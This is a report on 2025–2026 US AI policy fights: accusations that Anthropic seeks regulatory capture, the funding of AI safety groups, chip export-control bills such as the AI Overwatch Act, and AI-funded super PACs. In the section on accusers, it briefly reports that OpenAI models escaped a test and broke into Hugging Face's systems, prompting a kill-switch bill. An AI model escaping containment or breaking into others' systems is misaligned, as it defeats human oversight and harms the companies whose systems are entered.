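Sacks made a different accusation against Anthropic, that it was using safety to get rules written in its own favour. On 14 October 2025 he replied to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had described his fear of the technology. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

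Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He also said the company favoured rules with thresholds that spared small firms. A week later, Amodei added in a statement that Anthropic served tens of thousands of start-ups and had no reason to harm them. His reply addresses only part of the charge, because it covers start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models but not those that train their own. The latter compete with Anthropic, and a rule could hurt them without affecting its customers.

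LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). His venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic. Sacks also has a background in venture capital, and Axios asked whether he was in a position to accuse others of acting for financial gain.

Sacks left his White House post in 2026 but continued to advise Trump as chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In August, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he attacked a proposed body to test models before release as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue US driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

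In September Amodei proposed that the leading developers slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. Sacks replied "go ahead" in a post that Townhall reproduced in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI led the field and so could slow down without permission, and that asking for a regulatory framework first looked like blackmail. This was his most effective argument, because he was challenging Anthropic to prove its sincerity by making a sacrifice. But a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one, which is why Amodei wanted an agreement.

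### Who would pay for Amodei's plan?

At the end of November 2026 Amodei published a second essay with principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model (one of the most capable) or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control, and the government could block a model's release or training, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in early December that Sacks had again called this regulatory capture.

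To support the charge, Sacks would have to show that the law would cost Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, or that its enforcers would favour the company. The usual argument about cost is that a large firm pays about as much for an audit as a small one, so it can absorb the expense more easily. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) made this case, and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) also said that start-ups would find certification much harder than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would.

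Sacks's description is true only if the law applies to start-ups. Very few start-ups train frontier models, and SB 53, which Anthropic supported, used a revenue threshold to exempt small developers from its main duties. A federal law would also leave most small firms alone if it had a similar threshold. Without one, it would fit Sacks's description much better, so the threshold matters more than anyone's motives.

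The evidence is stronger for open models. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were warning Washington about the risks of powerful open models, and both sell access to closed ones, so they stand to gain from stricter treatment of open models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted. As in the dispute over SB 1047, the burden would fall hardest on developers that no longer control the models they have released and on the small firms that adapt those models. Townhall named Meta as the company with the most to lose.

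The waiting period could help or hurt Anthropic. Townhall put Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors could close much of that gap if only the leaders had to wait, but the leaders might stay ahead if every developer had to wait after each big advance. Anthropic has also accepted a small setback without any law requiring it. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

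Townhall also objected that Amodei's September essay left out legal liability, which grows with the harm a product does and so would cost Anthropic more than a fixed fee. Anthropic's record on liability is mixed. In 2024 it asked California to forgo penalties before harm occurred and rely on lawsuits afterward, which critics now accuse it of avoiding. A year later it supported SB 53, which contained no such liability.

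The second part of the charge concerns who would enforce the rules. Amodei suggested that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, could supply evaluators, and Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The people involved are closely connected. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. A law could address this by using government testers or excluding evaluators whose donors own shares in a developer. Some safety advocates want a stricter separation than Amodei does. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, said that "regulation should never come from industry", according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

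Arguments about Anthropic's sincerity are less conclusive. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that AI companies discourage their own employees from talking about extinction, which would be odd if fear were their marketing strategy. But a company might want to control the message for commercial reasons. On the other side, Alberto's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* argued that Anthropic won the administration over to oversight by showing how well its Mythos model could find security flaws. The White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a draft order about testing new models, apparently without including the rest of the industry. Trump then made the testing voluntary. The episode shows that Anthropic had access, but the flaws Mythos found were real.

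An opinion article in the Washington Examiner applied the charge to export controls too, listing bans on chip exports among the rules that Anthropic supposedly uses to hold back new competitors. Export limits do protect Anthropic from Chinese developers, but they don't burden American start-ups and might leave them more chips to buy.

### Where the safety groups' money comes from

Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion scheme by effective altruist billionaires. The accusation extended the 2023 complaints about funded congressional fellows to nearly every organisation that warned about AI.

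The largest donor is Coefficient Giving. It has given away about $7 billion, most of it from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and expected to give $2 billion in 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Much of the money goes to global health and animal welfare. Coefficient publishes a list of its grants, so critics have not had to uncover most of them. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started in 2019 with $55 million from the foundation and announced the gift at the time. The Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million, according to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. The Tarbell Center, which funds journalists who cover AI, got most of its money from Coefficient as of 2025 and discloses this, according to Amuse on X's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*.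 Tarbell publishes Transformer, which has investigated several of the industry's political groups. The funding is relevant to Transformer's reporting, although its findings can be checked against public filings.

Other groups depend on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to *Follow the Power*, by Amuse on X, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs his giving, recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI. Encode publicly lists the fund as a supporter, along with the Future of Life Institute, another safety group Tallinn helped found. Tallinn is also the only funder ControlAI has publicly named, according to *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji, 2026).

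Both donors also invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021 and Moskovitz took part, although Townhall wrongly reported that Moskovitz led it. This is the most serious fact behind the charge of a single network, because the two men could profit if the groups they fund persuaded Congress to pass rules that favored Anthropic.

This doesn't mean the groups serve Anthropic. ControlAI advised on the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to outlaw superintelligence, which would prevent Anthropic from building what it expects its models to become. An investor trying to protect his shares would hardly pay for that. Amuse on X, which is hostile to the safety groups, conceded that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's posts. The evidence supports a narrower criticism that many of these groups depend on a handful of donors, so their agreement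 with one another counts for less than it would if they had separate sources of money.

Some published figures for safety funding are misleading. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, put the spending of Moskovitz's network at $5.9 billion over six years, and the New York Post used the total in a story about how much doomers had spent. That is close to everything Coefficient has ever given, so it must include a great deal of work on health and animals. The same report's smaller figure of $611 million combined gifts to candidates and dark-money groups with gifts to safety organisations. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's coverage deceptive and noted that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff Mark Meadows helps run.

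Coefficient is popular with Anthropic executives, who have large fortunes to give away, and groups that take their money may soon find it difficult to convince people that they can be tough on Anthropic. TNW warned that independent scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on how much those companies are worth.

### Humans First and Jacob Coxon

Critics have had more success attacking campaigns that looked more spontaneous than they were. Humans First, which held public meetings against the power of AI companies, grew out of a project that the Center for AI Safety set up with early money from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). The Dossier reported that its founders included employees of the center, whose names did not appear on the group's website. In spring 2026 the group rebranded itself as conservative under Amy Kremer,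 a Trump ally who helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021. In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to require government approval of powerful models before release.

Kremer replied that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined, and that she had taken no money from Moskovitz and didn't know who he was. People at the group's meetings might still have wanted to know its origin. But the safety groups had not created the opinions of their allies on the right. Bannon had fought the ban on state laws a year earlier, before Humans First existed, and The Dossier allowed that his scepticism about AI might be genuine.

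Irreplaceable, which recruits students to protest against AI, is less open about its funding. According to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, the group offered organisers $2,000 a week and employs a strategist who also works for the Center for AI Safety, but its website names no donors.

The argument intensified on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 170 million views. Critics found that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, and that Calvin and two other safety advocates had shared his post within 15 minutes (Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026)). Coxon told Fox News that he had not worked with any third party. The news site Pirate Wires then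 reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had tried to book an interview for him the day after he resigned.

If that report is right, Coxon's answer was misleading, but that has no bearing on whether his warning was correct. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* noted that Pirate Wires did not dispute the warning. Planning publicity for a resignation is common, and a scholarship four years earlier is weak evidence that anybody was paying for his opinions.

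### Who makes the accusation

Many of the accusers have backers of their own. Jordan Schachtel, the publisher of The Dossier, wrote its article on Humans First, and in July 2026 he used the same argument about a single network of donors against the AI Kill Switch Act. That bill, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down and let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It followed an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). In September Senator Rand Paul blocked a separate kill-switch bill by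 the Republican John Kennedy (The New York Sun, *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'*).

Schachtel is the senior policy adviser of Innovation Council Action, according to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which also connected the group to paid social media posts. Model Republic also has a stake in the dispute, because it belongs to The Midas Project, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed. Johnston (2026) accepted in Model Republic's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that safety groups were well funded and deserved scepticism.

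Sacks endorsed Innovation Council Action when it launched in March 2026 and promised to spend $100 million. It is a dark-money group, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, so the public knows less about its funding than about Encode's or the Center for AI Safety's. A Utah filing lists three directors, two of them senior executives at Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded, according to *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim 2026). Craft replied that it was not a donor and that its employees could sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The directors' jobs are the same sort of connection that Sacks cites against METR, and they do not show that he controls the group or that Schachtel writes on his behalf.

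Some conservatives reject these attacks entirely. In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, Nicastro (2026) accused the White House of using effective altruism as a bogeyman.

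## The AI Overwatch Act and other chip bills, January–October 2026

Ten days after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, Representative Brian Mast of Florida introduced a bill that would let Congress block such sales one at a time. Mast chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which reviews foreign arms sales, and he wanted Congress to review advanced chip sales the same way.

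### What Mast proposed

The U.S. House's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would have required a licence to sell data-centre chips to companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, or to their foreign subsidiaries. It used the GAIN AI Act's limits on speed, density and memory to define the chips covered, and added any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more. The Commerce Department could not have used a blanket licence to meet the requirement.

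Exporters already needed a licence to sell H200s to China. Mast's bill added a notice to Congress and a waiting period, which he took from the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Under that law, the executive branch must notify Congress of major arms sales before approving them.

### One sale, step by step

If Nvidia had applied to sell 10,000 H200s to Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, the Commerce Department would have had to send the application to Mast's committee and the Senate Banking Committee before approving it, along with the number of chips, the buyer and the conditions of the licence. The department could have refused the application without involving Congress.

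The department would also have had to certify that enforceable safeguards ensured Tencent "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking, even indirectly. It would have had to certify that the sale would not leave American buyers short of chips or parts such as fast memory, or harm the American lead over China in total computing power.

These certificates might have stopped the sale without a vote. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, noted in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) that the Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. Any sale also adds to China's computing power, although officials could have argued that 10,000 chips were too few to matter. But the department that wanted the sale would have written the certificates, and the bill did not assign any outside body to check them.

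Congress would then have had 30 days to enact a joint resolution against the sale. Special rules would have sped the resolution to a vote, but both chambers would have had to pass it, and overriding a presidential veto would have taken a two-thirds vote in each. If Congress had not enacted the resolution in time, the department could have issued the licence.

The arms export record suggests that Congress would rarely have blocked a chip sale. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the 1976 law, and none has stopped a sale. Congress has more influence before the formal notice because, by custom, the State Department tells the committees about a sale weeks earlier and usually waits if a committee leader objects. The Trump administration broke with this custom in February 2025 to go ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Khawam doubted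 that a similar custom would develop for chips under an administration that opposed the law.

The bill's transitional rules would have had a more immediate effect, cancelling every existing licence for covered chips and freezing new ones until two weeks after the administration gave Congress a national security strategy. The strategy had to include an intelligence assessment of the main claim made by supporters of sales, that China would reduce its own chipmaking effort if it could buy American chips. The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could have shortened the freeze by finishing the strategy quickly.

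### The posts of 15 January

The bill attracted little public attention for four weeks. On 14 January 2026 the administration formally approved H200 sales to China, and the next morning conservative accounts on X began to attack Mast's bill. About a dozen accounts joined in within little more than a day. Their followings ranged from 16,000 to the 1.8 million of Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump. The Midas Project, the AI watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, compared the posts in Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* and counted the accounts that used the same wording or argument:

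| Wording or argument | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Winning, losing or dominating the "AI race" | 8 |
| The bill would "strip" Trump of power or control | 7 |
| It would hand control to Congress or Democrats | 5 |
| Trump's authority as "Commander in Chief" | 4 |
| It would give Congress or Democrats a "veto" | 4 |
| The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, by name | 3 |
| "Never Trumpers" and former Obama or Biden officials | 3 |
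| "Democrats and their Deep State partners" | 2 |
| "AI" typed with a small L in place of the capital I | 2 |

The most common phrases are the weakest evidence of coordination, because people on every side of the dispute, including Mast, talk about an AI race. The long phrase about the "Deep State" and the typing error are much better evidence that some accounts copied a text, because two people are unlikely to produce either by chance. However, both matches involve one account, "Not Jerome Powell". It posted later that day than the two accounts whose wording it shared, so it might have copied them rather than a script. That would not explain why so many accounts took up a month-old bill about chip licences on the same day.

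Model Republic also found that several of the accounts had apparently taken part in earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers to post. Two had acknowledged a paid partnership when promoting a film the firm was marketing. But Model Republic acknowledged that it had not proved that Influenceable or anyone else paid for the posts about Mast's bill, and that activists might have shared talking points without payment. Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine accounts that Model Republic could reach did not answer its questions, but it sent them on a Friday night, so the lack of replies shows very little. Loomer has denied taking money for her posts. Later investigations of tracked links and fake accounts looked more directly for the people behind such campaigns.

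On 17 January, without waiting for proof, Mast accused Huang of using "paid minions" and wrote that the influencers had copied Nvidia's talking points so closely that "you all made the same spelling error", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026). Only two of the influencers had made the error. Mast also called Nvidia a "woke DEI company", a partisan insult similar to those aimed at his bill.

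### The posts and the bill

Several posts falsely described the bill as the work of Democrats, and one claimed that "degenerate Democrats" had sponsored it. A Republican had introduced it, and every cosponsor was a Republican. Some of its supporters, including Brad Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation, had Democratic ties, but American Compass, Microsoft and the hawkish think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies also backed it.

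Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage" and warned that Jeffries could "greenlight" chip sales if Democrats won the House. The bill gave Congress no power to approve a sale. A House majority could not have blocked one on its own, so Jeffries would not have had the veto that other posts described.

The claim that the bill would take power from Trump had more basis. The bill would have ended existing licences and made his officials wait and write certificates before approving new ones. But it limited only his freedom to allow exports, so the account "Wall Street Mav" was wrong that the bill would hamper his ability to restrict them.

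Some critics also argued that the bill unconstitutionally intruded on the president's control of foreign affairs. Khawam answered that Congress has regulated exports by law for decades and that no court has struck down the similar procedure for arms. In 1998 Congress went further and took licensing of commercial satellites away from the Commerce Department because it was worried about technology reaching China.

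### Mast against Sacks

On the evening of 15 January David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, shared the post by Wall Street Mav with the comment "Correct". Reuters reported that the post also claimed Dario Amodei of Anthropic had hired former Biden staff to push the issue. Anthropic declined to comment on the claim or the bill. Sacks may have meant only to endorse the argument about presidential power, but he did not distinguish it from the post's mistakes.

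Mast told Axios (2026) that his job was "not to be a yes-man to David Sacks" or to Huang. In a public reply to Sacks, he praised Trump for keeping Blackwell chips and the best chipmaking machines from China. Mast added that Sacks was free to recommend H200 sales but that he himself advised against them. This let Mast oppose the H200 decision while blaming an adviser for it. An unnamed White House ally told Axios that Mast seemed to be competing to be "Huawei's Employee of the Month". The ally also objected that the bill would put foreign policy in the hands of whichever party controlled Congress.

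Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, made a milder version of the Huawei argument, saying that the administration's critics were "unintentionally" helping foreign competitors. Earlier in January, Huang had objected that the government had assigned export control to the Commerce Department "for good reason" and that one enforcer was "plenty". But the bill left enforcement with Commerce, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy already review licences. Huang's objection applies better to delay, since a buyer who has to wait an extra month for an answer may order from someone else.

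### The committee vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2. The Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick voted no without explaining why at the meeting, according to Mollenkamp's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. A third Republican, Darrell Issa of California, voted "present". He thought Congress was "not a good regulator" and wanted its review to come at the start of the licensing process, where it would be less likely to delay production.

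The posts had little visible effect on the committee, and they may have helped the bill. Reuters quoted one unnamed source who thought the bill's chances had improved after the campaign. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, blamed "influencers at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists" for spreading lies about the bill, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). His colleague Bill Huizenga of Michigan said people were "literally being paid" to hold such opinions. There was no proof of either claim, and the Midas Project's analysis did not mention foreign governments.

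The committee approved a stricter version than Mast's original. It kept the notice and waiting period for chips such as the H200 but banned sales of anything more powerful, including Blackwell, for at least two years. The president could not waive the ban, even in an emergency. The bill also barred any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached the lower limits, so that Nvidia could not design another chip like the H20 to fit just under the higher ones. Khawam considered the ban too rigid because a law stays in force after the reasons for it have changed. He preferred to let Congress review those sales as well.

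Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the compromise, which limited Trump's power over future sales, but he had wanted to ban the H200 too. Another Democrat proposed adding a statement that selling H200s to China, which Trump had just approved, endangered national security. The committee rejected the proposal along party lines.

Nvidia had more to lose from the ban than from the review. It reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The ban would have kept it from selling China each new generation of chips.

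### Location checks on exported chips

The Chip Security Act was aimed at smuggling. It would have required exporters to verify the location of their advanced chips and tell the government if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with them. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas led the Senate bill and Huizenga the House version, both introduced in May 2025.

They could have done this with inspections, statements from the companies holding the chips, or a signal from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). For the signal, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules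 out mainland China. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up. To fake a location, the smuggler would need a device near the server that could pass for the chip, for example by using a stolen copy of its secret key.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed a mandate for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" features on chips. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, so Foster is the only source for the account. Even if he is right, a feature that Nvidia can build may still fail or create security holes when companies use it on millions of chips.

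Industry groups also pointed out that some data centres have no internet connection, so chips there could not answer a signal. The bill's other methods could cover those sites, but they are easier to fool. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers used hair dryers to move labels from real servers to dummies that they showed to auditors. Cotton and Huizenga cited the case in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 20 March (Sen. Tom Cotton's office, 2026). They accepted that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that companies could sell abroad with more confidence if they knew where their chips went.

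The commercial objection came mainly from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepted that companies might have good reasons to track chips, but argued that a legal mandate would make American technology look government-controlled. China's complaint about alleged back doors in the H20 gives this argument some support. But Beijing complained when no such law existed, so rejecting the bill would not have removed the suspicion.

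The committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, not including the chipmakers' own costs.

### Chipmaking tools from allied countries

The Match Act dealt with the machines that China needs to make its own chips. The United States already restricted sales of many of these machines, but companies in allied countries could sell some that American firms could not. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate with another Republican and the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim.

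The bill would have told the Commerce and State Departments to persuade allies to adopt matching controls. If an ally refused, Washington would have applied American licensing rules to that country's companies. The threat mattered most to the Dutch firm ASML, whose deep ultraviolet machines use light to print circuits on silicon. ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

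The Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf, and American trade groups argued that the bill would harm diplomacy. The United States relies on Dutch cooperation to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and an ally may cooperate less after a threat. Supporters could reply that allies had less reason to negotiate as long as their companies profited from the gap. The bill would also weaken Nvidia's warning that Huawei will take its place in China, because it would limit Huawei's growth.

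### Renting chips instead of buying them

The Remote Access Security Act addressed cases such as a firm in Shenzhen renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), it would have let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote use of controlled chips when that use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The department's rule of November 2026 still depends largely on where chips are shipped and who uses the data centre, whereas the bill could have covered the rental itself.

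In September 2025 ITI (2025) had warned Congress that limits on access to American cloud services could slow the spread of American AI abroad, because foreign customers might choose another provider if they feared that Washington could cut them off. National security specialists answered in June 2026 with a letter organised by FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The letter listed remote access among the ways China was closing the gap. If Congress left remote access unrestricted, stricter controls on chip sales would give Chinese companies more reason to rent computing power.

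### Where the bills stood in October 2026

The Remote Access Security Act had passed the House but not the Senate. The other three bills had passed Mast's committee and were waiting on the annual defence bill. According to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate version of the Overwatch Act appeared on 30 April with sponsors from both parties.

In July Senate leaders agreed to put the Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts into a package of amendments to the defence bill, with a shorter ban on Blackwell. *Tech* (2026), a report posted by Senator Jim Banks's office, noted that the administration had not yet publicly stated its views on them. Democrats were then blocking debate on the defence bill over its cost and the war with Iran, not over chips. By late September the bill was stuck until after the November elections.

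ITI used the delay to ask Congress to remove all three measures. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 September that Anthropic, a member, had quit the association in response. The conservative groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action also broke with the industry, writing to House leaders that the bills were "urgently needed", according to Semafor, which reported that the White House opposed them. The House's version of the defence bill contained no comparable measures, so their survival depended on the same kind of private negotiation that had ended the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

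## Super PACs and the 2026 elections

The 2026 elections, which held up the defence bill, were the first in which AI investors and executives spent heavily on both sides of the debate over regulating AI. Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future wants one national AI law that overrides state laws. Public First, whose parent nonprofit takes money from Anthropic, wants stricter rules and would keep state laws until Congress passes a strong law. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, the networks agree on some points, including protecting children online. They disagree mainly about whether federal law should override state laws.

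### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million for candidates of both parties who favoured light regulation. It supports Democrats through one super PAC, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. It also funds Build American AI, the nonprofit that advertised for preemption and later paid for social media posts. Political consultants Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt run the network.

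Most of the money came from the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave a combined $50 million, and from Greg and Anna Brockman, who gave $25 million. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, Gizmodo reported. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave to American Mission. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000 through a separate entity called Perplex AI, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Perplexity is a government contractor, and federal law bars contractors from making such gifts themselves.

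In April 2026 the network had disclosed $50 million in donations but claimed to have raised $125 million. Days later it increased the claim to more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may include pledges and undisclosed gifts to the nonprofit. By July the super PAC had $31 million left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

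Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake raises a very large sum, spends some of it against a prominent critic, and spends smaller amounts on friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024 it spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and took credit when he lost. Ohio had become strongly Republican, so Brown might have lost anyway, but other politicians could still conclude that opposing the industry was dangerous.

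Leading the Future's advertisements often had little to do with AI. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement promoting Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate, as a "MAGA warrior". It mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination.

### Public First Action and its allies

Brad Carson, the former congressman whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation had lobbied for the GAIN AI Act, co-founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Its central organization is a nonprofit, Public First Action, with three affiliated super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and one also named Public First.

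Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, and most news outlets assumed the money would pay for election advertisements. In April the company told Transformer that it had barred using the gift to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* noted that Anthropic disclosed this only after a reporter asked about the ban on gifts from contractors, and that the mistaken belief had probably helped Public First look stronger than it was. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) announced that neither gift could be used to elect anyone to federal, state or local office.

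Anthropic's $40 million can indirectly support Public First Action's election work even if the group obeys the restriction on the gifts. Tax rules generally keep such nonprofits from spending half or more of their money on elections. If the group spends Anthropic's money on educating the public, it can spend nearly as much money from other donors on candidates without breaking that limit.

Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Carson has described some of the other donors in general terms, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, but the nonprofit does not publish a donor list. Voters can look up who gave most of Leading the Future's money but not Public First's, which is awkward for a group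 that campaigns for transparency. Transformer, whose publisher gets much of its funding from a donor to safety groups, made the same criticism.

Other committees supported the same side. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, funded You Can Push Back. AI workers and people with links to effective altruism backed Dream NYC. Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation.

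### The RAISE Act

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a former software engineer in his second term in the New York Assembly. Bores was running for Congress in the 12th District, which covers the middle of Manhattan, to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after more than 30 years in the House. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary was almost certain to win the general election.

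Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes had written the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Like California's SB 53, it applies only to the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each year they must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce risks, and they must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) wrote in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that the law mainly addresses disasters that could injure more than 50 people, such as an AI system helping someone engineer a virus.

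The state attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements. The sponsors first wanted fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. They cut these to $1 million and $3 million to match California more closely, according to *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

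Leading the Future had opposed the original bill and accepted the weaker one, but it still campaigned against Bores. Vlasto argued that Congress should regulate AI and that Bores was Anthropic's candidate. Alyssa Cass, who worked with the Bores campaign, thought the group wanted to show members of Congress that regulating AI would end their careers. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had fought SB 1047 and SB 53, partly agreed, telling Fortune that such groups were "sending a signal to other politicians". He included Public First, which wanted politicians to know that it would defend them.

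### Advertisements about Palantir

Bores had once worked for Palantir, which sells software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. In December 2025 Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on an advertisement against him. The next month it spent $326,000 on a second, which accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars by "building and selling the tech for ICE", according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). This charge was more damaging in a strongly Democratic district, where candidates were competing to oppose Trump, than the charge of writing the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that 84 per cent of New Yorkers supported in a June 2025 poll.

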